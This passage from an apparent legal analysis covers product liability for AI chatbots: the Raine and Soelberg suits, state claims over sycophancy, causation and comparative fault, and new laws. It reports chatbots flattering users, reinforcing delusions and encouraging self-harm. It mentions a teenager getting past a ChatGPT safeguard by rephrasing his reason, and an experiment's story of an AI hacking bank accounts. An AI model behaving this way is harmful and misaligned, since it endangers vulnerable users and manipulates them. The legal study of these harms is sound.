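In a filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, relying partly on what he had told the chatbot about his past. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he had said that he had several significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before using ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in the days and weeks before he died.

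Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died without ChatGPT, but they don't show that the chatbot had no effect. A product used by hundreds of millions of people will inevitably reach some who are already at risk. How the law treats a suicide that follows a company's wrongdoing is a separate question of causation. Adam's history is also relevant to the design claim, because it raises the question of how ChatGPT should have responded after he disclosed it. The memory system might have kept that disclosure available in later chats, where the model could have used it to recognise danger or to sound more intimate.

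OpenAI also blamed misuse and pointed to a help page that warns users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers without checking them, according to All Global News. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it to work. The misuse argument is stronger if Adam deliberately got around a safeguard, but the company should probably have expected this if a teenager could do it simply by giving the model a different reason for his question. A cut-off based on repeated flags might have been harder to get around this way.

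The court has not decided between these accounts, and the public cannot check OpenAI's reading of the conversations because the company filed them under seal. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* describes the sealed material as full transcripts, while All Global News describes it as excerpts. Excerpts, like Soelberg's videos, may not be typical of the whole.

### Two estates and one set of conversations

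Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT have led to lawsuits on behalf of both him and Adams, the person he killed. First County Bank sued in California state court for Adams's estate, and about three weeks later Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court for Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

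OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it while the state case continued. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Federal courts sometimes defer to a similar state case under the Colorado River doctrine, but he ruled that these two cases did not overlap enough to justify this. They alleged different harms, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had a defect or caused either death.

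Both estates can use the same evidence that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, but they have to connect it to different deaths. Adams had not chosen to use ChatGPT or accepted its terms, so arguments about a user's misuse apply less well to her estate's claim. But her estate has to address Soelberg's decision to kill her and whether OpenAI could have foreseen violence against someone other than the user.

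OpenAI is already contesting foreseeability in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Soelberg cases, foreseeability may depend heavily on the app layer. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without anyone at the company noticing, but safety flags or a human review would be evidence that the company had been warned.

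### Gemini on a school laptop

A lawsuit against Google shows that one company can offer the same family of models through several products. Parents in North Carolina allege that their 13-year-old daughter exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many about anxiety, depression and suicide, on a school-issued Chromebook. Love (2026) reports in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* that she often used AI Mode, a feature of Google Search. The parents say this went on for months before the school told them.

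Google trains Gemini and controls Search and the Chromebook's operating system. School administrators also have some control, because they can turn services on or off for students. The family's central complaint is that Google added Gemini to products it marketed as safe for schools, without fair warning. That claim concerns distribution and default settings at least as much as training, since a model that was reasonably safe for adults could still be a poor choice for a 13-year-old's school account.

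In the week of Love's report, Google began turning off its AI tools and Search by default for school accounts. Schools that turned Search back on had to accept its AI features too. This is good evidence that Google could change the default, but not an admission that the old default caused the girl's crisis. It also does not establish whether Google could have offered students Search without AI Mode, which would be more useful to schools than losing Search.

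Sending the girl's messages to the same Gemini version through both AI Mode and the ordinary Gemini app would help separate the effects of product design from those of model training, although both products might share an inadequate safeguard.

### The states' claims about engagement

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

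The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. In their cases, the families mainly describe sycophancy as a dangerous property of the product. The states also treat it, along with ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency.

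Intent to make a model sycophantic is harder to prove than the sycophancy itself, since a model can learn to flatter without anyone at the company intending it. The states would need training and launch records that show what executives wanted and what they knew about dependence. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update shows that users' reactions influenced the product, but not that OpenAI made the model sycophantic to keep people using it. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is some evidence against that purpose, though the company was also facing public criticism by then.

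The deception claims, like those in Kentucky's case against Character.AI, may not require the states to separate product design from model training. But a court would need to know where the danger comes from to order an effective fix.

### Whether a safer design was available

In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under this second test, a court considers whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost and what users would have lost.

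At the app layer, OpenAI could have checked ages, offered parental controls earlier or ended conversations after repeated flags. It introduced parental controls after Adam's death, which suggests that they were technically possible. Whether these safer designs would have helped him is harder to determine. A determined teenager might have opened another account, and an abrupt end to a conversation might have increased his distress.

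A safer model is harder to specify. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual analysis may not fit chatbots, because no programmer writes the reply that causes harm. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses certain words. But a claimant shouldn't need to explain those choices to show that a safer alternative existed. If another version of the model, given the same conversation, would have responded safely much more often, that is evidence of one.

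The alternative must have been feasible when the harm occurred. OpenAI released GPT-5 almost four months after Adam died, so its existence does not prove that OpenAI could have supplied an equally safe model in April 2025. The July 2022 guidance had existed for years by then, so it is a better comparison for feasibility, but the family would still have to show that refusing to discuss self-harm would have made Adam safer.

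### Design, speech and what a court could order

OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service" to keep the families from relying on product liability law. Courts have disagreed about similar arguments from social media companies. National Law Review contrasts a California ruling that treated Facebook as a service with a federal ruling that examined each disputed feature separately. Examining features separately seems more sensible for ChatGPT, since an age check is much easier to assess as a design than the chatbot's conversations as a whole. It would also favour claims about the app layer, because lawyers can identify a missing control more easily than a fault spread across a model's weights.

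The court in *Garcia* allowed design claims to proceed without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. But a claim about the app layer can also face a free speech defence. If the Raines ask for a cut-off that ends conversations about suicide methods, OpenAI could argue that the rule restricts speech by subject, even though software outside the model would enforce it.

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content supplied by others. This argument looks weak when ChatGPT writes a new reply, because OpenAI trained the model and ran the system that produced it. The argument might be stronger if ChatGPT had merely reproduced someone else's web page. An operator that rents another company's model could at least argue that the words came from a third party, which is harder for a company that owns both layers.

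Most of the remedies the Raines seek concern the app. They want mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and conversations that end automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. A court could check whether OpenAI had added these features, then have independent testers measure how often the features failed. In the separate stalking case, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep a user's account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order, Bloomberg Law reported. He could act within days because the order required no judgement about how to retrain a model.

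An order to make ChatGPT "less sycophantic" would be much harder to enforce. The parties would have to agree on how to define and test for sycophancy, and a model could pass the test while still encouraging dependence in other ways. An order against one version may also become useless when the company replaces that version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A better order for the model layer would specify part of the training or release process. For example, a court could bar OpenAI from rewarding a model for prolonging conversations with minors, and require tests with simulated users over many turns before each release. An independent examiner could check both against the company's training records. The court could then address the source of the behaviour without approving individual replies.

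## Legal tests of causation and rules for dividing responsibility

Before a court can award damages against an AI company, the claimant must prove that the company's fault caused the harm. If several companies were at fault, the court must divide the damages among them. Judges developed most of these rules in cases about fires, car crashes and toxic chemicals. The rules can cover harm that occurs only when a model and an app combine, but a court that considers the model and the app separately may reach a badly wrong result. Most of the rules below are American because most of the families have sued in American courts.

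### But-for causes and substantial factors

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In a civil case the claimant only has to show that this is more likely than not.

The but-for test works well against two companies whose products cause harm only in combination. If Leo's reply about the sister required both a sycophantic model and the user's stored complaints, removing either would have prevented it, so both are but-for causes. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, so neither company can defeat the test by blaming the other. In the invented replay, either repair would have prevented at least 80% of the harmful replies, well above the 50% a claimant needs.

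The but-for test fails when the model and the persona card would each have caused the harm alone. Suppose the model would have sided against the sister whatever the card said, and the card called for contempt for her so plainly that any model would have expressed it. Each company could truthfully say that fixing its own part would have changed nothing. Courts generally reject that argument and treat each part as a cause.

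In California, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It does not have to be the only cause, according to an attorney's analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026). The test usually includes the but-for test, since conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. But the test sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". A developer whose model does little damage when memory is empty might persuade jurors that its contribution was trivial, so they need to hear what the model did in the app the user actually had.

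### General and specific causation

General causation means that a product can cause a given kind of harm, and specific causation means that it harmed this particular person. The distinction matters most in cases about drugs and chemicals, where the claimant may have an illness that many people get anyway. Suicide and psychosis raise the same difficulty because they also occur among people who don't use companion apps.

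Evidence of general causation is limited for the most serious harms. The randomised trials of chatbots measured loneliness, dependence and attitudes towards friends. Nobody could ethically run a trial to see whether a chatbot causes suicide, so expert witnesses have to reason from smaller effects, case histories and transcripts. A judge can exclude an expert whose conclusions go too far beyond the evidence, which may end the case.

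Causation is harder to prove when a model and an app's memory system interact, because the developer's and operator's experts may each correctly show that their company's part rarely does harm without the other. A court that asked whether each part could cause the harm by itself might dismiss the claims against both companies, even if the combination often causes it. The court should instead ask whether the model can cause such harm in the kind of app the developer supplied it for, and whether the memory system can cause it when combined with the model the operator chose.

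Specific causation has two links, from the product to the reply and from the reply to the person. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the reply would have been harmless without memory, and a 60% chance that the user would have kept seeing the sister without the harmful reply. A defence expert could multiply these probabilities and get 48%, just short of the standard of proof. That calculation assumes that the links are independent and that only one reply mattered. The calculation would understate the case against memory if the same notes had produced dozens of similar replies over several months.

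### Foreseeability

A company is liable for harm caused by its carelessness only if it could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. It need not have foreseen the app's exact words or who the victim would be.

Foreseeability is the test most likely to separate two companies whose products together caused harm, because it requires that each could have anticipated what the other's product would do. A developer that sells model access to companion companies knows that they will add memory and personas. An operator can hardly claim that flattery was unforeseeable after the publicity over OpenAI's April 2025 update. But a developer might reasonably fail to anticipate a bug in one customer's memory system that recorded Leo's opinions as the user's, and an operator might reasonably fail to anticipate a fault that its supplier had found in testing but not disclosed.

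### When suicide or an earlier illness breaks the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's fault and the death. They made exceptions if the defendant's wrong had left the person unable to resist the impulse, or if the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a hospital or jail does. Many courts now put more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable.

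An operator will struggle to argue that suicide broke the chain of causation if its alleged fault was a missing safeguard against suicide, since the safeguard was meant to prevent such a death. The argument is weaker still if the user's messages had been flagged. A developer that released its model weights and never saw the messages can more plausibly argue that it could not have foreseen the death. The chain is also more likely to be broken if the user had left the app months before the death and something unrelated, such as a bereavement, had happened since.

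A defendant can use a user's earlier illness as a defence to causation only by arguing that the same harm would have happened anyway. If that is true, the chatbot was not a but-for cause. The user's unusual vulnerability is not a defence, because a defendant has to take its victim as it finds them. If flattery that would merely annoy most people pushes someone with a history of psychosis into a crisis, the company can be liable for the whole crisis. OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore helps the company only if it supports the argument that he would have died anyway.

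In many cases, the product will have made an existing illness worse. The company then owes damages for the worsening, to the extent that a jury can separate it from the rest of the harm.

### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, jurors who find that several parties caused the harm assign each a percentage of responsibility. They can also assign a percentage to the injured person, which reduces the damages that person receives. Under the California jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, the percentages must total 100, and jurors must ignore them when deciding the total damages.

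The list can include parties who are not in court. According to Justia's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants*, these "nonparties" include defendants who settled before trial and others the claimant never sued. A developer could therefore ask jurors to assign a share of responsibility to the company that supplied the memory system, or to the stranger who wrote Leo's persona.

A death or a breakdown is usually an indivisible injury, meaning nobody can say which portion came from which defendant. The traditional rule for such injuries is joint and several liability, under which the claimant can collect full damages from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Many American states have limited this rule. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but under Proposition 51 each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses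 such as suffering. Florida has largely abolished the rule.

Suppose our user has a history of depression. Over several months, Leo belittles the user's sister and calls the user's therapist "someone you pay to care". The user stops seeing both, and later attempts suicide and spends three weeks in hospital. The app's operator rents its model from a developer, and the user sues the operator and the developer in California.

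The developer blames the stored complaints, the operator blames the model, and both blame the user's depression. A replay shows that most of the harmful replies needed both the model and the stored complaints. The therapist's records show that the user had been stable for two years. The developer had marketed its model to companion companies, so it could have foreseen that the model would be combined with stored complaints. The jurors therefore find that both companies caused the harm.

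The jurors set the economic loss at $400,000 and the suffering at $600,000. They assign 45% of the responsibility to the operator, 35% to the developer, and 20% to the user for ignoring the therapist's warnings. A Shapley calculation might have given the two companies almost equal shares, but jurors can also weigh blame, and this operator had ignored its own safety flags.

| Situation | Developer pays | Operator pays | User receives |
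|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | $350,000 | $450,000 | $800,000 |
| Operator is bankrupt, negligence claim in California | $530,000 | $0 | $530,000 |
| Operator is bankrupt, strict liability for one defective product in California | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Operator is bankrupt, Florida's rule | $350,000 | $0 | $350,000 |
| Both can pay, and the operator has promised to cover the developer's losses | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

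In the California negligence case, the developer owes all of the recoverable economic loss ($320,000) but only its 35% share of the damages for suffering ($210,000). The strict liability figure is higher because California's courts have refused to apply Proposition 51, which divides damages for suffering by share of fault, among companies that supplied a single defective product. Whether a chatbot is a product or a service could therefore determine who bears the loss if an operator goes bankrupt, as well as whether the user wins.

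An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. A large developer may be able to demand one from a small app company, or cap its own liability to that company. These terms do not bind the injured user, who can still sue the developer. They only shift the loss between the two companies afterwards. If the app company is bankrupt, its promise may be worth very little, so a cautious developer would also require app companies to carry insurance.

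### The social media verdicts

No jury has yet divided responsibility for a chatbot's harm between a model developer and an app operator. The closest example tested in court is a lawsuit against Meta and Google by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health struggles (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

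On 25 March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows that the jurors had to decide whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., whether YouTube should have known of the danger to minors, and whether it had failed to warn them. The jurors answered yes to every question about both companies, by ten votes to two, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to Good Morning America. They awarded $3 million in compensation, with $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, and the same amounts again in punitive damages, according to MLex.

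The claim focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies asked for a new trial, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June. She said that Section 230 did not cover their design choices and that jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

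Content very likely made a difference, since nobody would scroll for hours through a feed with nothing worth watching. The harm may well have needed both the design and the posts. That doesn't undermine the verdict, because one of two necessary causes is enough for liability, even when a different rule protects the other.

The same separation would work for some parts of a companion app. Jurors could assess Linky's daily rewards without reading its characters' messages. But sycophancy appears only in the messages, so a court would have to let jurors consider them as evidence of how the company had trained or instructed the model. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in a claim about sycophancy, but the free speech defence might be a greater one.

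The 70–30 split is limited precedent for dividing responsibility between two layers of one product, because it divides responsibility between two companies that each ran a separate app. It does show that jurors will assign percentages of responsibility for a psychological injury that nobody can physically divide. The damages section of the *Verdict Form* gave jurors no method for calculating these percentages, so the percentages cannot be used to measure cause.

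That form also had lines for only Meta and YouTube. It had none for K.G.M.'s family, or for TikTok and Snap, which had been defendants until they settled. If jurors had assigned 40% of the responsibility to other parties and divided the rest between Meta and YouTube in the same proportion, Meta's share would have been 42%.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July 2026, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". To win its appeal on that argument, Meta has to overcome the substantial factor test, which does not require a single cause.

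A second trial in Los Angeles could have shown whether another jury would reach a similar result. But Meta settled with one of the two teenage plaintiffs days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap then settled too, Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November. In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by nearly every state and US territory. These settlements show that the companies take the lawsuits seriously, but they are poor evidence of causation because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

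### How lay people assign cause

Jurors bring their own ideas about causation to court. Carro and Lagnado tested these ideas in five experiments with people in Britain and the United States (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026). In the basic story, a user told an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role on a separate scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user an average of 42.

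The ratings depended heavily on who had chosen the harmful method. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the user averaged 82 and the AI 62. But people judged humans and AIs differently. When the roles were reversed and an AI asked for money while a human chose to hack, the human scored above 90 and the AI below 30.

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. Participants saw the company as a major cause, although it was far removed from the theft. They judged it about equally causal whether it had ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI. If jurors think the same way, a developer will not escape blame merely because its model acted unpredictably or someone else was using it.

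In the last experiment, a language model planned the theft and a separate software tool carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool averaged 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user had averaged 51 in an earlier experiment that presented the AI as a single system. Different people took part in the two experiments, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that how lawyers describe a product could change a verdict. Jurors might be less inclined to blame the user if lawyers described Leo as a model, a memory system and a persona.

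It is harder to predict how jurors would divide blame between the companies. Participants gave the higher rating to the component closest to the harm, but in a companion app the companies can dispute which component that is. The experiments also concerned a theft and did not include an app operator separate from the developer. Participants could rate several parties highly, whereas jurors filling in a verdict form must divide exactly 100% of the responsibility.

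### Which layer recent laws address

| Law | Start date | Who it covers | Main layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | App |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion platforms | App, with a duty concerning what the model writes about suicide |
| California's AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Both |
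| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers of finished products and components, among others | Both |

New York requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person. The law covers only systems that keep information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. The same model could therefore be covered in an app with memory but not in one without it. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

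SB 243 also puts its duties on the operator, but lets injured users sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A company such as OpenAI can count as an operator when it offers a companion directly to the public. A developer that only supplies a model to someone else's app has no equivalent duty. Both laws make it harder for an operator to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable, because they require operators to plan for that risk.

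AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that ruling out this standalone defence does not settle how to allocate responsibility. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. The developer in our dispute, for example, could argue that the operator's notes caused the harm.

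The EU directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so diagnosed depression could qualify but loneliness alone would not. Each member state must put the rules into national law. Older products generally remain under the previous rules, although a substantial modification can bring a product under the new rules.

A component's maker is liable if its component was defective and made the finished product defective. It has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from that product's manufacturer's instructions. The developer of Leo's model would probably use this defence and blame the memory system. But a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A developer that knew companion apps would add memory could not easily insist that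 the court judge its model alone.

If both companies are liable, each owes the user the full compensation. Neither can reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm, or exclude its liability to the user by contract. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It would probably not apply to a non-profit group that gave away a model, but a company that built the model into a commercial companion app could still be liable for the model's defects.

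Its evidence rules could help families most. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once the claimant shows a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can also obtain a presumption by showing that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

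The presumptions should make it easier to prove that a companion app was defective and harmed someone. They will help less in proving that the model was the defective component, unless the developer's records show it. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI companion.

### Proposals for assigning responsibility

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that courts can trace any harmful output to human choices at five stages: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and supervision after release. A model's developer chooses the process that makes some replies likely, even though it doesn't choose each reply. Hilbert would have a court decide what each party intended, whether its choices foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of responsibility it should bear. A party would bear more responsibility the more specifically it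 intended that kind of output and the better it could foresee the danger.

If a persona card says that Leo, a companion character, resents anyone who competes for the user's time, the operator has chosen jealousy quite specifically. A developer that rewarded thumbs-up ratings during training chose only a general tendency to please, so the operator should bear more of the responsibility for a jealous reply.

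Hilbert assigns the objective to investors and developers, but in practice operators set objectives too. Chai, for example, used a reward model to choose replies that would keep people talking. A court would need to ask who set each objective, regardless of which layer it ended up in.

Hilbert acknowledges that the layers influence one another and that courts must divide the shares by some rule, but the proposal doesn't specify one. For contributions that nobody can separate, the paper relies on joint and several liability, which several states have restricted. It also suggests pooled funds like the one for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine was responsible. A similar fund could compensate users of a bankrupt app, but would do little to identify which layer needs repair.

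Mukherjee and Chang use the AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. What the system pursued is evidence of their purpose, what it could predict is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. Mukherjee and Chang then give each link in their causal graph a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. If Leo's operator did nothing despite having risk scores that showed the user was in danger, its link would be heavy.

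For safeguards, they use a formula from a 1947 ruling by the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. This makes blame easier to discuss consistently, but it can't replace a test of what caused the reply. Mukherjee and Chang say that their framework does not address factual causation. A company might have acted very badly and still have made no difference to the conversation in question.

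Yao puts more emphasis on the interaction log. If a companion drifts towards encouraging self-harm without any instruction from the user, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift. This rule makes sense when one company builds the whole product. When different companies own the layers, "the developer" might mean the company that trained the model or the one that assembled the companion, and a persona card written by the operator could have caused the drift. Yao's rule on records is more useful here. If the company that controlled the logs failed to keep them, a court could draw a conclusion against it or make it prove its case.

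### Who should bear the loss

The case for holding the operator responsible is that it builds the product people use. It chooses the model, writes the instructions, keeps the notes and sees the user's distress develop over time. It can test the model and instructions together before launch and change the product quickly afterwards. New York's law and SB 243 reflect this view. But an operator that rents its model can't inspect the training or repair the weights, and it may not have the money to compensate people who are harmed.

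A model developer can fix a fault once for every app that uses its model. It also knows which behaviour it rewarded in training, and it is often richer than its customers. These are strong reasons to hold the developer liable when it knew about a fault and did not tell its customers. They are weaker when an operator used an ordinary model in a way the developer could not have anticipated. If developers faced unlimited liability for companion apps, they might refuse to supply models to them. Some operators would then turn to open models, many of which flatter users more.

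When a harm requires both the model's training and the app's design, the fairer rule is to hold the developer and the operator jointly liable to the user, provided that the developer could have foreseen how the operator would use its model. The user did not choose the model's supplier and should not have to prove which of two necessary causes was more important. The two companies chose to do business with each other, and the developer can check the operator's finances or require insurance before selling to it.

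The companies' final shares of the damages affect who makes repairs. Suppose a better memory system would cost the operator $600,000 and prevent $1 million of harm. By Hand's formula, the operator should install it. But if the operator expects to pay only half the damages, the system would save it $500,000, leaving it $100,000 worse off. The developer could make the repair worthwhile for the operator by contributing to the cost. If neither company acts, a court could assign the operator a larger share for rejecting a repair that would have cost less than the harm it prevented.
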